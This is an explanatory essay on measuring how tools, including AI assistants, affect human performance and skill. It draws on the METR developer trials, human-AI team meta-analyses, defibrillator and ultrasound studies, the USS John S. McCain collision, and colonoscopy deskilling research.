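METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 open-source developers who knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years. The developers worked on 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that they took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

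That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first experiment were an estimated 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster. Both margins of error are wide enough to include a slowdown. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers refused to join a study in which they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take them 20.

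The gains seem to vary between people and tasks, though the evidence is thin. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a forum post, estimates a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. It estimates a 25% speedup for the developer who gained most. The same selection problem affects these figures.

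Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people judging their own work. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. In Tan and colleagues' health study, patients' ratings of how prepared they were did not correlate significantly with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. A test should therefore score the work itself and treat users' opinions as a separate result.

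A tester can separate subject knowledge from operating skill by giving each participant a short unaided test in the subject and a separate exercise with the tool on a topic everyone knows. Suppose a company is testing an AI tool for analysing sales figures. If analysts who have never used it do well and keen AI users from other departments do badly, the AI users need to learn about the data, and a course on prompting is unlikely to help them much. If the analysts also do badly but improve after a week of practice, they lacked operating skill.

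### Whether people and AI do better together

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together reduced performance in tasks that involved making a decision and improved it in creating content. It helped when people were better than the AI, but usually made the result worse when the AI was better.

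The same researchers have since examined generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers. AI agents carried out the analysis and can update it as new experiments appear. It reports differences in standard deviations, the usual unit for combining tests with different scales. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 above people alone, but 0.35 below the better of people or AI alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination scored at about the 36th percentile of the results that the better of the two achieved alone.

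The AI was evidently useful in most of these experiments, but users did not get its full benefit. Results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. Combinations of people and AI did better where each handled different parts of the work, though other features of those experiments might explain that. The researchers checked only small samples of what the agents had extracted from the papers.

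Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the analysis, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. The other comparisons could show whether a tool helped, but not how much of its ability people failed to use.

Many experiments may also test people before they have had a fair chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies behind the 2024 analysis and found that most did not tell participants whether their answers were right. The combination of human and AI tended to do better in the studies that did. Explanations from the AI were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and with worse results when they did not. These associations are tentative, but they are a reason to test users on their first day with a tool and again after some weeks of practice on tasks with known answers.

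### Common mistakes

Simulated users are quick and cheap, but their results can differ from those of real people. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with an AI model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the real people, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in customer service. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to an AI agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most simulated customers gave all their details at the start and stayed polite. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a simulator based on GPT-4o.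 In a small trial, instructions to act more like a person made some simulated habits more realistic but reduced the overall resemblance to people. Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for broad comparisons, provided that people then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

Expert testers can produce equally misleading results. A doctor who tries a medical chatbot will mention the sudden onset of a headache without being asked. The chatbot may also treat the doctor differently. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) presented 41 models with the same mental health cases as if they came from a clinician, a caregiver or the person affected. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and the others simpler, more hedged advice. Experts belong in the test as a fourth group, but their results cannot replace the public's.

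Without a control group, almost any tool looks useful. Bean and colleagues could have reported that chatbots helped about a third of people name a relevant condition, and nobody would have known that people with a search engine did better. METR's second experiment shows that control groups become harder to recruit once people depend on a tool, and METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and tasks that researchers choose in advance. An employer can get a comparison more easily by scoring ordinary users on a set of cases before introducing the tool.

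## Choosing between a complex tool and a simpler one

Scores from a test of ordinary users can also help an employer choose between two tools. The choice depends on how well the available operators will do with each tool, both in routine work and when something goes wrong. Bean's experiment with medical chatbots showed that the more capable tool isn't always the better choice.

### Simple inside and simple to operate

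A tool can be simple inside and hard to operate. A carpenter may need years to learn to use a chisel well, though it is only a piece of steel with a handle. An automated external defibrillator, found in many railway stations and gyms, is complex inside but easy to operate. Its software analyses the heart's rhythm to determine whether an electric shock would help. The operator switches it on, sticks two pads where the pictures show, stands clear and, on many models, presses a button when prompted.

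An automated external defibrillator takes little skill to use. In *Comparison of naive sixth-grade children with trained professionals in the use of an automated external defibrillator*, Gundry and colleagues (1999) tested 15 untrained schoolchildren and 22 emergency medical technicians and paramedics on a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, and the professionals took 67. Everyone in both groups placed the pads acceptably and kept clear of the patient during the shock.

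Training and experience therefore made a difference of 23 seconds. That matters in a cardiac arrest, but a bystander who starts at once will usually finish before a professional who needs several minutes to arrive. However, the test included only 15 children and used a mock patient, which is less frightening than a real one.

Training still helps. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, tested 236 medical students in their first week at university and found that they performed better after brief instructions. In *Attitudes and Skills in Basic Life Support after Two Types of Training* (2024), 67 of 68 trained secondary-school pupils gave an effective shock with a defibrillator, even though only 20 did everything correctly and in the right order.

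Hospital staff can do badly with a device that requires more skill. To operate a clinical defibrillator manually, they have to recognise the heart rhythm, choose the energy and charge the machine. *Hands-On Defibrillation Skills of Pediatric Acute Care Providers* (2018) tested doctors and nurses at a children's hospital in a simulated cardiac arrest and rated their skills as poor. Those who had used the same model before were significantly faster than those who had used a different model or none. The tests differ too much to compare the scores directly, but medical knowledge evidently did not make up for unfamiliarity with the machine.

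People also forget how to use an easy tool. In *Learning of Basic Life Support through the Flipped Classroom in Secondary Schoolchildren* (2023), about 95% of pupils gave an effective shock with a defibrillator just after training and about 98% six months later, but fewer did at twelve months.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that skilled operators score E with a complex tool and unskilled operators score N, while everyone scores S with a simpler tool. If skilled operators do a share p of the work, the complex tool's average score is pE + (1 − p)N. It beats the simpler tool when:

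p > (S − N)/(E − N)

The numerator is how much worse an unskilled operator does with the complex tool than with the simpler one, and the denominator is how much difference skill makes with the complex tool.

Suppose skilled operators score 95 with the complex tool (E), unskilled operators score 60 with it (N), and everyone scores 80 with the simpler tool (S). The complex tool is then better on average if more than 20/35, or 57%, of operators are skilled. An office where 70% are skilled would average 84.5 with the complex tool, so it should choose that one. If some skilled operators leave and the share falls to 50%, the average drops to 77.5, which is 2.5 points below the simpler tool. The Army had a similar problem with its Patriot crews.

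An employer needs to account for the share of operators who are skilled only when performance with the simpler tool falls between that of unskilled operators and that of experts using the complex tool. If unskilled operators already do better with the complex tool than with the simpler one, the skilled share doesn't affect the choice. If even experts do worse with the complex tool, training operators won't make it the better option.

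The calculation should use the share of work done by skilled operators, which may differ from their share of the staff. In an office where 70% of operators are skilled, the figure might be 30% on the night shift, where the complex tool would average only 70.5. If the tool has to work at night, the employer should do a separate calculation for that shift.

Small errors in the test scores can also shift the break-even share. If the simpler tool's true score could be anywhere from 77 to 83, the break-even share could be from 49% to 66%. An office where 60% of operators are skilled couldn't tell from such an imprecise test which tool is better for it. It could test more people, or accept that the tools are about equally good and choose the cheaper one.

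Some employers can use both tools. If half the operators are skilled and use the complex tool while the rest use the simpler one, the average is 87.5, higher than with either tool alone. But the employer has to maintain two tools and two sets of instructions, and operators who switch between them may get confused. Using both works best where the jobs are separate. A hospital could keep automated defibrillators in its corridors and clinical ones in intensive care.

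A designer can also change which tool is the better choice by making the complex one easier for beginners. If N rises from 60 to 75, the break-even share falls from 57% to 25%.

### AI-guided ultrasound

AI has made parts of ultrasound much easier for beginners. Learning to position and tilt a probe to get the set of standard views needed for a heart scan normally takes long training. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use*, gave eight nurses software that analysed the image and displayed instructions for moving the probe. The nurses had never scanned a heart before, and each scanned 30 patients after a short course.

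Cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 98.8% of patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5%. Baloescu and colleagues reported a similar result for lungs in *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts* (2025). Health workers with AI guidance produced scans of diagnostic quality in 98.3% of 176 patients, about the same rate as experts without it.

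Neither experiment included beginners working without AI, so we can't say exactly how much the guidance added. It probably added a great deal, because few people could find ten standard views of a heart unaided after a short course. But the operators only took the images, and the hospital still needed experts to interpret them. An employer who counted only the nurses' training would underestimate the skill the whole service requires.

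In *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps*, Stringer and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that also interprets the scans. Novices swept a low-cost probe across the abdomens of 400 pregnant women in Zambia and the United States, and the software estimated how far along each pregnancy was. Its average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using standard equipment.

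For this one measurement, the complex tool almost eliminated the advantage of skill. But a sonographer scanning the same woman might also notice a badly placed placenta or a second baby. If the clinic expects the scan to catch those too, it has to include them in the test, because the measurement is only one part of a sonographer's job.

### Touchscreens and buttons in cars

A new interface can also make an easy task harder. In 2022 the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare tested eleven new cars and a 2005 Volvo V70 with ordinary buttons. Drivers did tasks such as turning on the seat heating, tuning the radio and dimming the instrument lights while travelling at 110 km/h on a disused airfield. They could practise with the controls beforehand.

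In the old Volvo, the tasks took 10 seconds, during which the car travelled 306 metres. In the slowest car, an MG Marvel R, they took about 45 seconds, and the car travelled 1,372 metres. They took about 30 seconds in the BMW iX, but less than 14 seconds in two of the cars with touchscreens, the Dacia Sandero and the Volvo C40.

This magazine test used few drivers and measured time instead of accidents. The best touchscreens were only about 4 seconds slower than the buttons, while the worst was more than 30 seconds slower than the best touchscreens. The layout of the controls therefore seems to have mattered more than whether they were on a screen. Buttons have a particular advantage for a driver, who can find them by touch while watching the road, but they would have much less of an advantage for someone adjusting the heating in a parked car.

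### The USS John S. McCain

The US Navy had also put important controls on a touchscreen. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) describes the collision that followed.

At 5:19 the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering while also controlling the ship's speed. He ordered a sailor at the next station, called the lee helm, to take over the throttles. During the transfer, steering moved to the lee helm as well, and nobody noticed. The helmsman reported that he had lost steering, but it had worked throughout and was now controlled from the lee helm.

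The transfer also centred the rudder, which the helmsman had been holding slightly to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left. When the commanding officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller, because the two throttles were not linked. The right propeller kept its speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. The crew regained control after about three minutes, too late to avoid the tanker. The ships collided at about 5:24, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* puts the damage at more than $223 million.

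The crew could probably have prevented the collision by pressing the emergency override button on the console, which would have restored steering, according to the accident investigators' findings reprinted in PassageMaker. The investigators also found that the touchscreen's design made the crew's errors more likely, that the written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations, and that the crew's training had not ensured they could do it. The sailors on watch were acutely fatigued.

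Investigators gave different weight to these causes. The Navy's 2017 report listed the sailors' insufficient knowledge of the system among the causes, but not the system's design. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, by the NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigators, gave the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the steering system's backup mode as a contributing factor. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* explains that this mode removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by accident.

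Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains why the ship was in that mode. The commanding officer had become used to the mode partly because, during sea trials, he could not understand some of the system's automated functions. Sailors told investigators that they regularly disabled the touchscreen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the controls.

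Tools are often hard to compare because a supplier will demonstrate a complex tool with all its safeguards on, while operators who find it confusing may work in a simpler mode without them. A fair test lets people use the tool as they would at work, including their usual shortcuts.

After the accident, the Navy surveyed its crews and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said the touchscreen helm controls had become "just overly complex". The Navy decided to install physical throttles on all destroyers with this system.

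Task & Purpose quotes the investigators as saying that physical throttles give "immediate and tactile feedback". They make it easier to tell whether both propellers are turning at the same speed, which was one of the problems on the McCain. Physical throttles alone would not have stopped the steering from moving to the wrong station. The survey recorded what sailors preferred, which is weaker evidence than a timed test of both designs.

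Going back to a simpler control also took time and money. Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems for Arleigh Burke* (2020) reports a $27.4 million contract for bridge systems that included throttle kits. Crews were still learning to use the new throttles in May 2023, according to Sullivan's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (2023). An employer who is unsure about a complex tool should therefore try it in one place before replacing the old one everywhere.

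### Failures and rare events

The McCain's controls might have scored quite well in a test on an ordinary day at sea. Rare events have little effect on an average score, so an employer has to account for the harm from failures separately.

If the scores represent the percentage of cases done correctly, operators in the office where 70% are skilled make 155 errors per 1,000 cases with the complex tool and 200 with the simpler one. If each error costs £100, the complex tool saves £4,500 per 1,000 cases.

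Suppose that each tool also fails once per 1,000 cases, and that a failure costs £20,000 unless the operator recovers from it. If operators recover from half of the complex tool's failures and 80% of the simpler tool's, the expected losses per 1,000 cases are £10,000 for the complex tool and £4,000 for the simpler one. The simpler tool is now cheaper overall by £1,500. If both tools failed half as often, the complex tool would be cheaper by £1,500. Few employers know a new tool's failure rate that precisely, so they should check whether they would still choose the same tool if the rate were twice as high.

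Researchers have studied whether operators recover less well from failures when a tool does more of the work, which they call a higher degree of automation. A medical system with a low degree of automation might only alert a doctor to abnormal symptoms. A more automated one would combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, a still more automated one would recommend a treatment, and the most automated would deliver the drug through a pump.

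Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but makes failures worse. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is their own 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and correlated that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after the automation broke down. With more automation, people also tended to have a lower workload and poorer situation awareness.

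The trade-off looked sharpest where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action, with correlations of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a failure. This may be because people who still choose the action themselves have to keep following the situation. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the −0.90 appears to come from just two experiments.

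The wider result is also limited because most of the participants were students. The researchers had to work with rankings because few of the original studies reported the size of their effects. The correlations therefore indicate how consistently performance changed, and an employer cannot use them to estimate how many failures operators would miss.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Situation awareness improved with more automation, and the crews did not perform worse after failures. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple experiments to complex work.

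Wickens and his colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The failures were in the plant, for example a valve that did not close, while the automation that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. The researchers did not measure routine performance, and they measured situation awareness by asking which readings were important instead of what the readings were. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a real difference. The crews also reported feeling more out of touch when the automation did more.

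The first objection is the most important, because a tool that keeps working may well help people deal with a fault elsewhere. The nuclear study is some evidence of that, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the automation had given the crews wrong instructions. Wickens and his colleagues accept that the question remains open for experienced operators in complex jobs.

A more recent experiment found a smaller loss in performance than the meta-analysis might suggest. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the automation moved aircraft out of each other's way. For the others, it only highlighted pairs that might come too close and left the decision to the student. Each version missed 6 of 30 conflicts.

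Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. Those with the less automated version raised more false alarms. A 12-second delay might be harmless if the aircraft are several minutes apart but disastrous if they are close, so the employer has to compare the delay with the time available to resolve a conflict.

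These students also saw six failures in an afternoon, which gave them a reason to keep watching. At work, an operator may go months without one. An employer should therefore include a failure that participants aren't expecting, and record how they handle the first failure separately from later ones. If they recover poorly, a version of the tool that provides the analysis but leaves the decision to the operator may help.

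### When complexity is worth its training cost

The time people spend learning a complex tool also counts against it. Suppose each person handles 1,000 cases a year, getting 60% right in the first year, while learning, and 95% after that. If people leave after two years, skilled people do only half the work, even if everyone learns successfully. Each person gets 1,550 cases right, compared with 1,600 using a simpler tool that scores 80%, so the complex tool is the worse choice even if the training is free.

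If people stay for three years, each gets 2,500 cases right instead of 2,400. Training that costs £6,000 then costs £60 for each extra correct case, which is worth paying if an error costs £100. Training that costs £12,000 would not be worth the money. Shortening the learning period to three months would help more than keeping people for a third year, because each person would get about 210 extra cases right within two years.

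Real learners improve gradually, and some never reach the expert score. The employer can replace these figures with results from a trial, and should add the cost of failures and of keeping people in practice. It can also reduce losses during training by giving beginners only part of the tool, much as some AI tutors withhold full answers. Alternatively, beginners can use the simpler tool on real cases while they practise with the complex one on old cases.

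The complex tool is most likely to be worth choosing when it does something valuable that the simpler one can't, the same people use it often, and they stay in the job long after learning it. An intensive care team that regularly uses one model of defibrillator may meet those conditions. A railway station does not, because its defibrillator may be used only once in several years, by whoever is nearest.

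## Checking whether experienced users lose skill

A hospital or airline that depends on skilled operators also needs to know whether they stay skilled once a tool does part of their work. Results from everyday work can hide a loss of skill, because the tool makes up for it. The organization therefore has to test the same operators with the tool switched off.

A sound test measures unaided performance before the tool arrives and again after a period of use, on comparable cases. It also measures a similar group who did not get the tool. If the first group's unaided score goes from A₁ to A₂ and the comparison group's goes from B₁ to B₂, the tool's effect on skill is:

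(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

Suppose insurance clerks spot 80% of faulty claims before they get an AI tool, and 72% a year later when they work without it. Over the same year, clerks in an office that never had the tool go from 79% to 76%. The tool accounts for about 5 points of the 8-point fall. The other 3 would probably have happened anyway, perhaps because the claims had become harder to judge. An employer who introduces a tool one office at a time can easily get a comparison group by choosing at random which offices get it first.

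Asking people whether they are losing skill is much easier, but it measures only their perception. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) reports a survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey of lung specialists, also covered how they perceive the risk. Such surveys are evidence that clinicians are worried, but doctors can worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice a real one.

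### What can spoil the comparison

Most of the direct evidence on AI and experienced users comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

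That rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study described below, doctors found adenomas in 14.8% of patients under 60 and 35.6% of older patients. If the share of older patients fell from 60% to 50%, the detection rate would drop from about 27% to 25% even if no doctor's skill changed. Researchers can adjust for patient differences they have recorded, such as age and sex, but not for those they haven't.

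Effort is harder to separate from skill. A doctor who knows that the tool is off today may hurry, or may be used to waiting for a marker to appear. Either lowers the detection rate, but the doctor might return to normal as soon as somebody pointed it out. A tester can time each examination and then ask for a few with a fixed minimum time. The doctor still has the skill if detection recovers at once, but had probably lost some if it recovers only after weeks of practice.

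Performance also changes over time for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a new manager, a busier schedule or ordinary learning. A comparison group accounts for many of these. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study with a comparison group, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received an AI tool and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The gain relative to the comparison group was therefore about 4.9 points, slightly more than the 4.2-point rise at the facilities with the tool. But the doctors had the tool available in the second period, so the study measured the benefit of having it, not what they could do without it.

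Chance can also look like a loss of skill, especially in small samples. A doctor who had an unusually good three months will probably have a more ordinary three months next (regression to the mean). To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, a study needs roughly 820 examinations in each period, far more than most doctors do in a few months. A hospital can therefore test a department this way more easily than a single doctor.

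### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling from AI. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 and switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations to allow doctors time to get used to the tool.

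Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had practised for an average of nearly 28 years. Before the tool arrived, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The margin of error for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The fall is unlikely to be pure chance, but it has several possible causes besides lost skill.

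Total examinations at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors could have found fewer adenomas simply because they were tired or hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, so the study cannot show whether they were hurrying or had become less capable.

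The patients changed too. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers detection, but included more men, which raises it. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they could adjust much less for the reasons for referral, which were unknown for more than a third of patients.

Regression to the mean may also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, dropped by 12 percentage points, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression could explain the larger drops at the better centres. The same may be true of individual doctors. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is well within the margin of error. Much of the overall fall therefore came from a few doctors with very good results in the first period.

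The examinations done with the tool are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these, a smaller share than they had found unaided before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant. Randomised trials had suggested that such tools would raise detection by about 8 percentage points. If only unaided skill had changed, detection with the tool should have been higher. Detection may have fallen both with and without the tool because doctors looked less carefully once they had it, because of the extra workload, or because the patients were different.

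The fall also did not extend to advanced adenomas, the most worrying growths. The average number found per examination was 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are uncommon, so the study could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They told The Hospitalist that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Such a change would matter to a patient examined without the tool, but it does not necessarily mean that doctors have lost skill. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months.

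In a published letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may have shifted their attention. A doctor who expects the tool to spot adenomas might scan each image less closely and spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as the hospital preserves the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. The idea is reasonable, but the study does not directly support it because it did not record where doctors looked. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

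Budzyń and colleagues also noted that earlier trials may have overstated how much these tools help, because doctors who alternate between working with and without AI may get worse without it. In Poland, detection on days with the tool was 2.9 points higher than on days without it, but 3.1 points lower than in the months before the tool was introduced. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI. At the Veterans hospitals, detection rose where doctors had the tool, and the comparison facilities had not received it, so deskilling in the comparison group cannot explain that gain.

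### Studies from Japan and Norway

Two later studies did not find a decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed experienced doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre put the detection tool in half of its examination rooms, and the same doctors worked in rooms with and without it. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

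They then plotted running totals of how far doctors' results were above or below expectations. When working without the tool, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept up a higher rate, and those who had started lower showed no significant change. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the tool on its team. The editorial also says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but this cannot be right because every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

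Over three years, better training or practice could have offset a loss of skill caused by the tool. Every doctor at the centre had used it, so the centre had no unexposed doctors for comparison.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed something else in the Japanese results. Doctors had found more large adenomas and cancers in the rooms without the tool. Henry and East suggest that the tool may distract doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers counted 31 invasive cancers without the tool and 16 with it. They argued that the numbers were small and that the cancers, about 2 cm across on average, were too big for the tool to make much difference. (The reply also gives rates of 1.8% and 0.7%, a wider gap than these counts imply for two groups of 2,356.)

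The researchers think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways they had not measured. That is plausible, but it weakens their main finding. If patients in the rooms without the tool were still sicker after matching, unaided detection may have looked better than it was.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after its removal. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies across the three periods. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, that looked 5 mm or larger.

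The experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these changes was significant. Three of the six did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the final rate was no better than the first. These doctors were still learning, as were the trainees in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), so the experienced group's results are better evidence about deskilling.

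| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, each with over 2,000 colonoscopies | Experienced doctors at one centre | 6 with over 1,000 colonoscopies, 7 with 100 to 1,000 |
| Examinations | 1,443 without the tool | 2,356 with the tool, 2,356 without | 5,013 across three phases |
| When doctors worked unaided | Before the tool, then on days when it was off | In rooms without the tool, over three years | Before the tool, then after its removal |
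| What counted as success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No significant change in either group |
| Comparison group without the tool | None | None | None |

### Why the three studies disagree

The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the tool is gone. A temporary effect would suggest a habit of waiting for the marker more than a lost skill. It would also be easy to miss in Norway, where the last phase ran for months and an average could hide a few bad weeks at the start. However, the Japanese doctors also kept switching between working with and without the tool, and they did not get worse.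 If switching causes the problem, something at the Japanese centre must have prevented or concealed it.

The studies also counted adenomas differently. The Polish measure included adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one left out anything under 5 mm. AI tools mainly help doctors find small growths, so doctors may stop looking carefully for those. A loss of skill limited to adenomas under 5 mm could therefore appear in the Polish results but not in the Norwegian ones. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change in Poland, which is consistent with this explanation. Such a loss would pose less risk to patients, because the smallest growths rarely become dangerous.

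The experienced Norwegians may also have relied on the tool very little, since it did not improve their results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have been reluctant to let software help them. If they mostly ignored the tool, it was unlikely to erode their skill.

A real loss of 3 or 4 points would fit both the Norwegian and the Polish results. The Norwegian margin of error for experienced doctors runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, and the smallest fall within the Polish margin is 1.6 points. The Norwegian study is decent evidence against a lasting loss as large as 6 points, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

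The Polish and Norwegian studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, who told Scientific American that more work is needed to confirm the phenomenon. Reviews can easily give a more one-sided picture. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) appraises nine main studies of AI in diagnosis, and only the Polish study is about whether doctors keep their colonoscopy skills. Sánchez does, however, treat such results as signals that need further testing.

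Although it is too early to assume that experienced doctors will lose their skill, a hospital introducing such a tool has good reason to track detection with and without it, so that it quickly notices any drop in unaided detection. The most useful new study would follow doctors who have the tool and similar doctors who don't, record inspection times, and measure both groups' detection without the tool for several months.

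### Pilots and hand-flying

Airline pilots have used extensive automation for much longer than doctors have. Bainbridge expected automation to weaken both an operator's feel for the controls and the knowledge needed to diagnose problems. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined the physical and mental sides of flying separately.

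Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. With only the autopilot off, they steered by hand, following steering instructions from the computer's flight director. With the flight director off too, they had to use the instruments to work out where to steer. In the most demanding condition, they also had to keep track of where they were and what came next. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the researchers counted the tasks on which a pilot made at least one significant error in speed, altitude or course.

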